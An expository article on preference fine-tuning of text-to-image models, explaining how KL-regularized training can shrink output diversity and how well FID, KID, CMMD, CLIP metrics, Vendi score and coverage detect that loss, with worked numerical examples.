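# Can FID, KID, MMD and CLIP metrics detect diversity loss from preference fine-tuning?

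## How preference fine-tuning can reduce diversity

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX, is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most such models start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a user can change the seed to get another picture from the same prompt. Zhang and Liu (2026) note in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* that in the flow models now in common use, a given seed and prompt always yield the same image. The variety of a model's output for one prompt is therefore how much its images differ across seeds.

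Preference fine-tuning further trains an image generator, called the base model, to produce images that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. People usually prefer the tuned model's images, but those images may also be more alike. Researchers can check for this with pooled metrics such as FID, which compare one large set of images with another, or with per-prompt measures, which compare several images generated from the same prompt. Whether a metric detects a loss of diversity depends on the kind of loss, and researchers can predict much about that from the training objective.

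### From human choices to a reward

A reward model is a network that scores an image for a given prompt, and fine-tuning trains the image generator to raise that score. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application in which users write a prompt, see two images and pick one or declare a tie. They trained PickScore on 583,747 of these examples, starting from CLIP, a network that maps images and texts to vectors in one shared space. The score is the inner product of the prompt and image vectors, times a constant. On unseen prompts, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human "experts" (friends and colleagues of the researchers) and 56.8% for random guessing. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, trained HPSv2 in much the same way, on 645,090 choices by hired annotators without special training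 in art.

Both models score one image at a time, but diversity is a property of a set, as Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*. Four copies of a picture receive as much reward as four different pictures with the same score, so the reward does not encourage variety.

A single score also hides disagreement among people. When Wu and colleagues had people compare images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, the annotators agreed with one another only 65.2% of the time. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers image A to image B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the reward. A gap of one unit then means that 73% of people would choose A and 27% would choose B, so B's lower score doesn't mean that it is a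 bad image.

There are two main ways to train on these preferences. One is reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces images, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more probable. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a popular version of this to flow models. The method generates a group of images for one prompt, then makes images that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable.

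Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) devised direct preference optimization (DPO) for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against the base model's. Its best-known image version, Diffusion-DPO, applies this comparison along the whole chain of denoising steps, as the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes.

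### The objective and its optimum

The two routes look different but share a target. For a prompt c, both seek the distribution p over images x that maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over images from the tuned model, of the log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. The penalty is necessary because maximizing reward alone leads to what *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls distribution collapse.

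The problem has an exact solution:

p*(x | c) = p_base(x | c) · exp(r(x, c) / β) / Z(c)

Here Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, so the optimum is the base model reweighted according to the reward. DPO solves the same equation for the reward, which gives r = β log(p* / p_base) + β log Z. The Z term is the same for any two images with the same prompt, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. Human choices can then be expressed directly in terms of the generator's own probabilities, which allows a simple classification loss on pairs to replace reinforcement learning.

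GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, divide the optimum for one output by the optimum for another, which removes Z again:

log [p*(A) / p*(B)] = log [p_base(A) / p_base(B)] + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

A difference in reward, in other words, becomes a difference in log probability, magnified by 1/β.

### A style with a 5% share

Suppose that for the prompt "a fox in the snow" the base model produces photographs 95% of the time and woodcuts 5% of the time. Every photograph has the same reward, and every woodcut's reward is one unit lower. At β = 0.5 the formula multiplies the woodcuts' weight by exp(−2), about 0.135, so their share falls to 0.05 × 0.135 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.135), or 0.7%. The last column below uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)^M, which Onoda and colleagues also use, for the probability that an outcome of probability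 p appears at least once in M images.

| β | Share of woodcuts | Rise in average reward | Chance of a woodcut in 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | none | 64% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.031 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.043 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.049 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0002% | just under 0.05 | below 0.01% |

The average reward can rise by at most 0.05, because only 5% of the images could score higher. A developer tracking the reward would see almost no change between β = 0.25 and β = 0.1, even though woodcuts would fall from one image in a thousand to about one in four hundred thousand. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 27% of people would have picked the woodcut over the photograph.

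The penalty does little to stop this. Deleting all the woodcuts produces a KL divergence of −log 0.95, about 0.051. At β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.026 and the reward rises by 0.05, so deleting them scores higher than leaving the base model unchanged. The penalty is small because this direction of the KL divergence averages over the tuned model's images. *TMPO* (2026) explains that an output whose probability has dropped to zero adds nothing to that average, however common it was before.

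Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that as β approaches zero, an image model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring image. If several images tie for the top score, they share the probability in the same proportions as in the base model. Few real images tie, though, and when β is small, even a tiny difference in reward can nearly eliminate the lower-scoring image. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 between two outputs that were equally likely under the base model makes the higher-scoring one about 10^43 times as probable as the other.

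If woodcuts scored as well as photographs, the ratio of photographs to woodcuts would stay at 19 to 1 for every β. If woodcuts scored one unit higher, they would outnumber photographs once β fell below about 0.34, and photographs would keep getting rarer as β fell further. Whether a style disappears therefore depends on its starting share, the reward gap and β together, not on rarity alone.

### Does the KL penalty protect diversity?

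Rafailov and colleagues say that the KL term serves partly to preserve diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a related result: for any β above zero, the optimum leaves a nonzero probability on every output that the base model could produce. The proof is correct, but it gives little assurance that diversity will survive, because a nonzero probability can be as tiny as one in 10^43.

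GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that under common settings collapse is the correct solution to the problem as posed, and would occur even with perfect optimization and unlimited computing power. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure to the expected-reward term, which the KL term opposes. These positions are closer than they sound, because the base model's variety survives only if β is large relative to the reward gaps. GX-Chen and colleagues' algebra also applies to images, but they ran their larger experiments on language models and on models that generate molecules. How large β is in practice, relative to the gaps that an image reward model produces, has to be measured.

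One natural response is to swap the two distributions in the divergence, so that it averages over the base model's images instead. This "forward" KL penalty grows without limit as the probability of any base output goes to zero. For this case, GX-Chen and colleagues' formula gives the woodcuts a share of 1.7% at β = 0.5 and 1.0% at β = 0.25. These shares are higher than the previous 0.7% and 0.1%, but most of the woodcuts are still lost.

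Experiments with other penalties have been inconclusive. In *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, Sun, Xia and colleagues found the best balance of preference scores and diversity with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two directions of KL divergence. Chiang, Duan and colleagues (2026) also favour it in *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training*, which tests two models that build images token by token. But their diversity scores differ only slightly between penalties on one of the models, and the ranking of the penalties changes with the benchmark and the measure.

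### What happens on the way to the optimum

The formula describes the model that perfect training would produce. Actual training can stop well short of that optimum or lose outputs that the optimum would have kept.

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, which means that the generator learns only from images it has just produced. Liu, Li and colleagues show that, as a result, the KL penalty cannot restore a kind of image that the model has stopped producing. The gradient, including the part from the KL penalty, is an average over the current model's samples, so a kind of image missing from those samples contributes nothing to it. The public Flow-GRPO models were trained with groups of 24 images. At that size, a style with a 5% share is missing from 29% of groups, a style with a 0.7% share from 84%, and a style with a 0.1% share from 98%.

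DPO on a fixed set of image pairs does not have this problem in the same form, because a woodcut in the set stays there whatever the model now produces. But if the woodcut is the rejected image in its pair, each pass through the data lowers its probability again.

Preference fine-tuning can also reduce diversity by changing how the network maps random noise to images. The noise itself stays as varied as before, because the network does not control it. Zhang and Liu describe how raising the probability of one rewarded image changes this mapping so that neighbouring seeds produce the same image.

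Their results also complicate the idea that a model can only lose what it does not sample. They found 31 prompts about spatial relations ("a cup left of an umbrella") that the base model got wrong in all 32 attempts. After training on other prompts, the model got them right 93% of the time. The same network weights serve every prompt, so training on some prompts also changes the outputs for others. This sharing would also speed the removal of a style that the reward model penalizes on every prompt.

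### Three kinds of loss

People who say a tuned model has "lost diversity" may mean any of three things, each of which can occur without the others.

**Within-prompt diversity** is variation among outputs for one prompt. When it falls, a user who asks for four pictures of a fox gets four that look almost the same. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, different seeds gave nearly identical images. This loss matters most to users who are still deciding what they want, because they need different options to compare.

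**Across-prompt diversity** is variation among outputs for different prompts. It falls when a model gives every image the same look, such as the same lighting and finish for a minimalist poster and a street scene. Within-prompt diversity can stay fairly high if different seeds still change the composition. The objective above treats each prompt separately and does not by itself predict this loss of across-prompt diversity, but a bias that the reward model has on *every* prompt would produce it. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) blames such biases. In one of its examples, the reward model, a later version of HPSv2, gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered image for a minimalist prompt, while a human rater scored it low. The loss affects anyone who needs the prompt to control the style,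 and developers who use generated images to train other networks.

**Vanished minority styles** are kinds of output that the base model rarely produced for a prompt and the tuned model practically never does. The woodcuts are one case. Because these styles were already rare, the remaining images can vary almost as much as before. This loss matters more in pictures of people. Onoda and colleagues note that a narrow range of appearances can reflect or amplify demographic skew. If a model asked for "a doctor" showed some group in 5% of its images and now shows it in 0.1%, a user who generates 20 images will most likely never see that group.

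Some losses of diversity are desirable. Rafailov and colleagues open by arguing that a language model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. The equivalent for images is a fox with five legs. If five-legged foxes replaced the woodcuts in the table, every number would stay the same, but the developer would want the fall from 5% to 0.1%. The objective contains a reward and a base probability, and neither records why people liked an image less.

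Any measure that counts all variation alike has the same ambiguity, because a drop in variation can mean that the model makes fewer mistakes. In Zhang and Liu's tests, the base model placed two objects as the prompt asked in 16% of its images, and the tuned model did so in 94%. Tuning removed most of the incorrect arrangements, which had also added variety to the base model's images.

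## How the metrics are computed

Almost all of these metrics first use an encoder, a pretrained network that turns each image into a vector of numbers, its features. The metric then compares these vectors instead of pixels, which are a poor basis for comparison. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) points out that moving a picture sideways by one pixel can put it far from the original in pixel space, although a person would see the same picture.

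The encoder matters as much as the formula. If an encoder gives a photograph of a fox and a woodcut of a fox nearly the same vector, no later step can separate them. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) demonstrate the encoder's importance in *M3-Score*, a study of metrics for medical images. They kept the scoring rule fixed, varied the encoder, and measured how well the scores distinguished real brain scans from generated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.819 with an encoder trained on radiology images, 0.582 with CLIP, and 0.555 with Inception, the encoder used in FID.

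### FID

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, to evaluate generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. Their encoder is Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They ignore the classes and keep the 2,048 features from the network's last pooling layer. For each set of images they compute the mean vector m and the covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Then

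FID = ‖m − m_ref‖² + Tr(C + C_ref − 2(C · C_ref)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second term uses the trace (Tr), which is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. This term is zero when the two covariance matrices match and grows as they diverge.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (m − m_ref)² + (s − s_ref)², where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. If the reference set has a standard deviation of 1, a generator with the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an FID of 0.25. A generator with the right standard deviation and a mean that is off by 0.5 has the same FID. *D-Judge*, a 2024 comparison of generated and natural images, describes FID as an assessment of both quality and diversity. FID does reflect both, but it combines them into one number, so readers can't tell from the score which of them changed.

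The formula gives an exact distance only when both distributions are normal. Heusel and colleagues chose the normal distribution because it has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. Inception features are not normally distributed. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) ran three standard normality tests on the features of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of captioned pictures, and all three rejected normality with p-values of virtually zero.

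### Why a few thousand images are too few for FID

*Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) compared the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Both sets come from the same source, so the distance between them should be close to zero. But with 10,000 images per sample, FID was about 8.1 and still falling as the samples grew.

FID estimates from finite samples tend to be too high for two reasons. First, FID is never negative, so when the true value is zero, any chance difference between the two samples raises the estimate. Second, the covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate. Two thousand images vary around their mean in at most 1,999 directions, so the estimated spread is exactly zero in at least 49 directions, even if the generator's output varies in them.

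Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images to compute a reliable FID for Stable Diffusion. Researchers test preference-tuned models on far fewer prompts. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026), for instance, uses the 424 test prompts of Pick-a-Pic. Reaching 20,000 images would take 48 images per prompt.

*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that FID's bias depends on the generator, so comparing two models at the same sample size does not cancel it. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed an example with 2,048 features in which FID estimates from even 50,000 images reliably rank two models in the wrong order. The estimates also vary very little between samples, which makes a wrong value look trustworthy. No unbiased estimator of FID exists, so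 Chong and Forsyth extrapolate from finite samples to an infinite one and call the result FID∞.

The bias in FID also favours a generator that varies slightly too little, so a small uniform loss of spread can improve the expected score. With a single normally distributed feature and ten images in each set, the generator with the lowest expected FID has a standard deviation 14% below the reference set's, because a narrower generator adds less sampling noise. With 2,048 independent features of equal variance and 10,000 images in each set, the gap is about 5%. Inception features are neither independent nor equally variable, so the real gap will differ, but the bias will still favour too little variation.

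### MMD, KID and CMMD

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works directly from pairs of images. It needs a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two feature vectors. For generated images x and reference images y,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

MMD² is the average similarity within the generated set plus the average similarity within the reference set, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. Suppose the similarity kernel is 1 for two images in the same style and 0 otherwise. If half the reference images are woodcuts and half are photographs, but the generator makes only photographs, the average similarity is 1 within the generated set, 0.5 within the reference set, and 0.5 between the sets. MMD² is then 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. If the generator made half woodcuts and half photographs, all three averages would be 0.5 and MMD² would be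 zero.

Gretton and colleagues developed MMD as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) cites their 2012 paper, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, as the source of the measure. The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition, in which MMD is the largest difference between a function's average values on the two samples, over all functions in a certain class.

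The usual estimator never compares an image with itself, which makes it unbiased at any sample size. If the two distributions match, its values scatter around zero, and some are negative. A simpler version includes the self-comparisons and is biased, though *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that it still converges to the right value as the samples grow.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues proposed, is the squared MMD between Inception features with the kernel

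k(x, y) = (x·y / d + 1)³

where x·y is the inner product and d is the number of features, 2,048. Because the power is three, KID compares the means, variances and skewness of the two sets and nothing finer. It does not assume a normal distribution. In the CIFAR-10 comparison it was essentially zero at 2,000 images, where FID was still large. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so the researchers recommend averaging several estimates from small samples. In their own experiments they averaged 100 estimates from 1,000 images each.

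CMMD, from Jayasumana and colleagues, replaces both the encoder and the kernel. The features come from a large version of CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, compared with about a million for Inception. The kernel is the Gaussian

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

with σ = 10, and the researchers multiply the result by 1,000 to make it readable. A Gaussian kernel is "characteristic", which means that the true MMD is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical. The width σ still affects how much each difference counts. If σ is much larger than the distances between vectors, CMMD comes close to measuring only the distance between the two means. Jayasumana and colleagues report that changing the width did not significantly affect the metric's overall trends.

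MMD depends much less on sample size than FID does. When Nishankar and colleagues varied the sample size twentyfold, their MMD score changed by a factor of 1.05 and FID by a factor of 2.52.

The case for CMMD over FID and KID rests largely on image quality. Jayasumana and colleagues made a worse version of Muse, a text-to-image model, by stopping its image generation early. Raters preferred the full model's image for 92.5% of 1,633 prompts. Lower scores are better on all three metrics. The full model scored better than the worse version on CMMD (0.72 against 0.95) but worse on FID (21.4 against 18.4) and KID (0.0105 against 0.0080). The researchers used the same seeds for both models so that the content of the images would match. This suits a test of quality, but it means the result is no evidence that CMMD detects a loss of diversity.

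### Photographs or base-model samples as the reference set

Any metric that compares two sets of images needs a reference set, which determines what the metric measures. With real photographs, such as COCO's, it measures how closely the generated images match them in realism and variety. With samples from the base model, it measures how much fine-tuning has changed the generator's output.

The same change can lower the distance to a set of photographs and raise the distance to the base model's samples. Suppose tuning removes the woodcuts from a model's pictures of a fox in the snow. The photographs include no woodcuts, so the tuned model's pictures become more like them, and the distance tends to fall. The true distance from the base model rises because the tuned model no longer produces the same mix of pictures. It would also rise if tuning removed five-legged foxes or made every picture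 sharper, because it measures all change, good and bad.

The base model is a better reference than a photograph collection for measuring lost diversity, because the loss is by definition a change from what the base model produced. Researchers can also generate as many images per prompt as they want from the base model. A photograph collection usually has only one picture per caption, so it can't be used to measure how much pictures for that caption could vary.

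Jiang and colleagues report FID as a measure of "prior preservation", meaning how much of the original model's behaviour survives tuning, and report diversity separately. The label suits FID when it is computed against samples from the base model. If it is computed against photographs, a tuned model that behaves exactly like the base model could still have a high FID, because the base model's own samples never matched the photographs.

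A researcher who uses base-model samples should also compare two batches from the base model, made with different seeds. This gives the metric's value when the model has not changed, which should be about zero for KID and CMMD but can be several points for FID. The tuned model should also use different seeds from the base model, because the unbiased MMD estimator assumes that the two sets are independent, and images made from the same noise by two related models are not.

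Every image must also be processed the same way. Jayasumana and colleagues cite a finding by Parmar and colleagues that resizing and compression alone can shift FID significantly.

### Metrics with CLIP in their names

At least five measures use CLIP, and papers do not always specify which one they report. Several of these measures use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

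- CLIP score, also called CLIP-T, is the cosine similarity between an image and its prompt, averaged over the images. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), a survey, gives a version multiplied by 2.5, so values from different papers can be on different scales.
- CLIP-I, in the same survey, is the average cosine similarity between generated images and real ones.
- CLIP-FID applies the FID formula to CLIP features instead of Inception features.
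- CMMD applies MMD with a Gaussian kernel to CLIP features.
- CLIP diversity is the average distance between the CLIP features of several images for the same prompt.

Of these metrics, only CLIP diversity measures diversity directly. The CLIP score rates each image separately, as a reward model does, so four copies of one good picture can have a high CLIP score and a CLIP diversity of zero.

CLIP-FID replaces the Inception features in FID with CLIP features. According to *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023), Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed this change because they found that patterns resembling ImageNet classes strongly influence FID. Stein and colleagues later suggested DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. The choice of encoder can reverse a ranking. In a comparison in *BRICS* (2023), a generator called Projected GAN had the best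 (lowest) FID of all the methods but the worst (highest) CLIP-FID. CLIP-FID is otherwise the same as FID, so it still assumes normality and needs large samples.

### Average distance between images for one prompt

The most direct way to measure within-prompt diversity is to generate M images for a prompt, measure the distance d between every two of them, and take the average:

D = 2 / (M(M − 1)) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), over all pairs i < j

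Four images per prompt give six pairs. The researcher then averages D over the prompts. This average requires no reference set, but it means little without the base model's average for comparison.

*It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) tries to make image models more varied by adjusting their starting noise, and it uses several distances between images. LPIPS compares a network's internal features for two images location by location, so moving a fox from left to right counts as a difference. DreamSim is a distance trained to match human judgments of similarity. Distances between DINOv2 or CLIP features depend more on what is in the picture. These measures can disagree. For example, a model that always draws the same fox in different places may look varied by LPIPS but uniform by CLIP. Once the images exist, reporting two of these measures takes little extra computation.

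LPIPS needs paired images, which Nishankar and colleagues list as a limitation for comparing generated sets with real ones. This isn't a problem here because any two outputs for the same prompt make a pair.

The expected value of this average is the same for two images per prompt as for fifty, so a small M adds noise but no bias. Averaging over prompts removes most of the noise. Harrington and colleagues measured a mean DreamSim distance of 0.262 for SDXL-Turbo with ordinary random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.094 across test samples. Over 500 prompts, that spread would give a standard error of about 0.004. A fall from 0.26 to 0.24 would then be easy to detect with only four images per prompt.

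Some papers compute the average slightly differently. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes a version called IntDiv that also counts each item's distance to itself, which is always zero. For four completely different images, IntDiv is 0.75 and D is 1. Values are comparable only if they come from the same formula, encoder and number of images.

Liu, Li and colleagues use a measure of this kind during training, adding a bonus to each image's reward for its dissimilarity from the other images in its group. A measure used as a training target is a weaker check afterwards, because the model may have learned to increase the distance in ways that people would not count as variety. Measuring the distance with a different encoder gives a fairer test.

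### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. The calculation starts with a table K of the similarity between every two images, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely unlike. Dividing K by the number of images n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ are never negative and add up to one, like a set of probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

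Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Suppose a set of four fox pictures contains two identical photographs and two identical woodcuts, and the similarity between a photograph and a woodcut is 0. The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, so the score is 2, which is the number of distinct pictures. The table below compares this case with others.

| Four images | Mean pairwise distance D | Vendi score |
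|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one completely different | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.93 |
| All completely different | 1 | 4 |

The second and fourth rows have the same average distance, but the Vendi score is much lower for the set with duplicates. Friedman and Dieng found a real case of this disagreement among models that generate molecules. One model ranked among the most diverse by IntDiv and last by the Vendi score, because its molecules were dissimilar on average but included clusters of exact or near copies. The Vendi score better describes the diversity a user sees when they ask for four pictures and get three copies.

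Harrington and colleagues computed the score for four images per prompt, using similarities from DINOv2. With ordinary seeds, SDXL-Turbo averaged 2.000 and FLUX.1 [schnell] 2.013, so four images from either model contained about as much variety as two unrelated ones. After the researchers adjusted SDXL-Turbo's starting noise, the score was 4.000 every time. The score cannot exceed the number of images, so it could not register any further gain. A second version of the method also scored 4.000, although its DreamSim distance was higher, at 0.474 compared with 0.457 for the first.

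The maximum Vendi Score depends on the number of images, so every model in a comparison needs the same number. The score also depends on the choice of similarity function. Friedman and Dieng warn that pure noise can score highly because the metric uses no reference set, so they advise pairing it with a measure of quality.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order q, which replaces the entropy above with log(Σ λᵢ^q) / (1 − q). Low orders give more weight to rare items, and high orders are more sensitive to duplicates. For 95 identical photographs and 5 identical woodcuts, the ordinary score (order 1) is 1.22 and the order-0.1 score is 1.85. Both fall to 1 if the woodcuts disappear, so the order-0.1 score drops more. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. That range seems right for detecting the loss of a minority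 style, provided the sample is large enough to contain the style in the first place.

### Recall and coverage

Recall and coverage estimate how much of the reference set's variety the generator reproduces. Both draw a sphere around each image in feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. They differ in whose spheres they use:

- Recall is the share of reference images that lie inside at least one *generated* image's sphere.
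- Coverage is the share of reference images whose *own* sphere contains at least one generated image.

For example, suppose five reference images lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, three generated images lie at 0, 0.1 and 9, and k = 1. The generated image at 9 is an outlier. Its nearest generated neighbour is 8.9 away, so its sphere extends to 0.1 and contains four of the reference images. The sphere around the generated image at 0 contains the fifth. Recall is therefore 100%, although the generator made nothing between 0.1 and 9. Coverage is only 40%, because the spheres around the reference images each have a radius of 1, and only those around 0 and 1 contain a generated image.

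Naeem and colleagues proposed coverage for this reason, arguing that generators tend to produce more outliers than real data contain. The weakness of recall matters especially for detecting lost diversity. Thinning out the generated images makes their spheres larger, so recall can rise when a generator drops part of the data, as Nishankar and colleagues found. Precision and density use the same spheres to measure realism, or how well generated images fit within the reference set. A model that repeats one good picture can score well on both.

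If a generator matches the real distribution perfectly, coverage averages 1 − 1/2^k for large real and generated sets of equal size, whatever the encoder. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 and 10,000 images in each set, which gives 96.9%.

Their formula for smaller samples also gives the effect of losing a minority style. Suppose that woodcuts make up 5% of 10,000 reference images, that tuning cuts their share of 10,000 generated images to 0.1% without otherwise changing them, and that the encoder cleanly separates woodcuts from the other images. The 10 remaining woodcuts cover only 9.5% of the 500 in the reference set, and total coverage falls from 96.9% to 92.9%. The drop is noticeable, but it can never be much larger than the style's original share.

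### Pooled and per-prompt results

Researchers can compute most of these measures either on all images pooled together or separately for each prompt. The results can be very different because almost no pairs of images in a pooled set share a prompt. With 1,000 prompts and four images each, only one pair in 1,333 does, and there are none when each prompt has one image, as in the usual COCO test.

Suppose two images for the same prompt are 0.4 apart on average and two images for different prompts are 0.8 apart. If tuning halves the distance within prompts to 0.2, the per-prompt average also halves, but the pooled average only falls from 0.7997 to 0.7995. If tuning instead gives every image the same look, reducing the distance between prompts to 0.6, the pooled average falls to 0.6 and the per-prompt average stays at 0.4. A study needs both averages because the pooled one tracks diversity across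 prompts and the per-prompt one tracks diversity within them.

If images for different prompts had no similarity, the pooled Vendi score for these 1,000 prompts would be 1,000 times the geometric mean of the per-prompt scores. A fall from 2 to 1 within every prompt would then halve the pooled score, from 2,000 to 1,000. Real encoders are far from this ideal. Friedman and Dieng used the cosine similarity of Inception features on ImageNet photographs, which span 1,000 classes, and got a pooled score of only 43.9.

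FID is impractical for single prompts because it would need thousands of images for each one. With KID and CMMD, a researcher could compare four images from the tuned model with four from the base model for each prompt, then average the results across prompts. Each estimate would be very noisy, but the average would be unbiased if negative values are kept. Coverage needs more than four images per prompt. With only four and k = 3, the sphere around each reference image extends to the farthest of the other three, so almost every reference image counts as covered. At least twenty images per prompt would be safer.

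The table lists what each metric requires. "Images per prompt" is the minimum for its usual form, and the totals are for the pooled set.

| Metric | Encoder | Reference set needed | Images per prompt needed | What a higher value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception | Yes | 1, with more than 20,000 in total | Means or covariances further from the reference set |
| CLIP-FID | CLIP | Yes | 1, also with a large total | The same, in CLIP's feature space |
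| KID | Inception | Yes | 1, with about 1,000 or more in total | Generated images further from the reference set |
| CMMD | CLIP | Yes | 1, and small totals are usable | Generated images further from the reference set |
| CLIP score | CLIP | No, only the prompts | 1 | Better match between image and prompt |
| CLIP diversity | CLIP | No | 2, often 4 or more | More variation within prompts |
| Mean pairwise distance | LPIPS, DreamSim or DINOv2 | No | 2, often 4 or more | More variation within prompts |
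| Vendi score, per prompt | Any, often DINOv2 | No | 2 or more, the same number for every model | More effectively distinct images |
| Recall | Any, often an ImageNet classifier | Yes | 1 if pooled, with tens of thousands in total | More reference images inside the generated images' spheres |
| Coverage | Any, often an ImageNet classifier | Yes | 1 if pooled, with about 10,000 in total; about 20 if per prompt | More reference images with a generated image nearby |

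## What can be proved about the metrics' blind spots

Some losses of diversity leave a metric's value almost or exactly unchanged, whatever the encoder. The metrics' definitions are enough to show which losses these are. Calculations below without a named source are original and use only those definitions. Most of the examples use the base model's samples as the reference set, and many use a single feature instead of 2,048 so readers can check them by hand.

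### Removing a rare style

Suppose a share ε of the base model's images are woodcuts and the rest are photographs. Tuning removes the woodcuts and leaves the photographs as they were. As noted earlier, MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages on the two sets. For any such function f,

average of f for the base model = (1 − ε) · average over photographs + ε · average over woodcuts

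For the tuned model, the average of f is just the average over photographs. Subtracting one from the other leaves ε times the difference between the woodcut average and the photograph average. This is true of every f, so it is true of the largest difference too, and squaring gives

MMD²(base, tuned) = ε² · MMD²(woodcuts, photographs)

This rule matches the earlier example of a model that loses its woodcuts, which were half of its output. With a similarity of 1 within a style and 0 between styles, the squared MMD between the styles is 2, and a quarter of that is the 0.5 found earlier. For a style that makes up 5% of the output, the factor is 0.0025 instead of 0.25. The rule holds for every kernel, so it applies to both KID and CMMD.

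Sampling noise makes such small values hard to detect. For two batches from the same model, the estimate has a standard deviation proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of images in each batch. Halving ε cuts the signal to a quarter, so a researcher needs about four times as many images to bring the noise down to match. (This assumes that the photographs vary among themselves, as they do in practice.)

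Suppose two styles are normally distributed along one feature, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 3 apart. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, removing a style that makes up 5% of the images produces a squared MMD three standard deviations above zero at about 1,000 images per set. If the style makes up 2.5% of the images, reaching that level takes about 4,000 images per set.

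Counting a style takes far fewer images than a pooled metric, but someone has to name the missing style in advance, which the metric doesn't require. If 5% of a model's images were still woodcuts, the chance of seeing none in 59 images would be below 5%. For a style with a 2.5% share, the same test takes 119 images, only about twice as many.

FID can also give nearly the same score to the loss of a style as to a small shift in every image. In the one-feature example with a 5% style, the base model has a mean of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 and a variance of 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 9 = 1.4275, so its standard deviation is 1.195. The tuned model, which has lost the style, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. FID is therefore 0.15² + 0.195², or about 0.060. Shifting every image by a quarter of a standard deviation, without losing any style, would give a slightly higher FID of 0.25² = 0.0625.

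| Share of images removed | Squared MMD, relative to that between the two styles | FID | Shift of every image that gives the same FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.209 | 0.46 standard deviations |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.060 | 0.25 |
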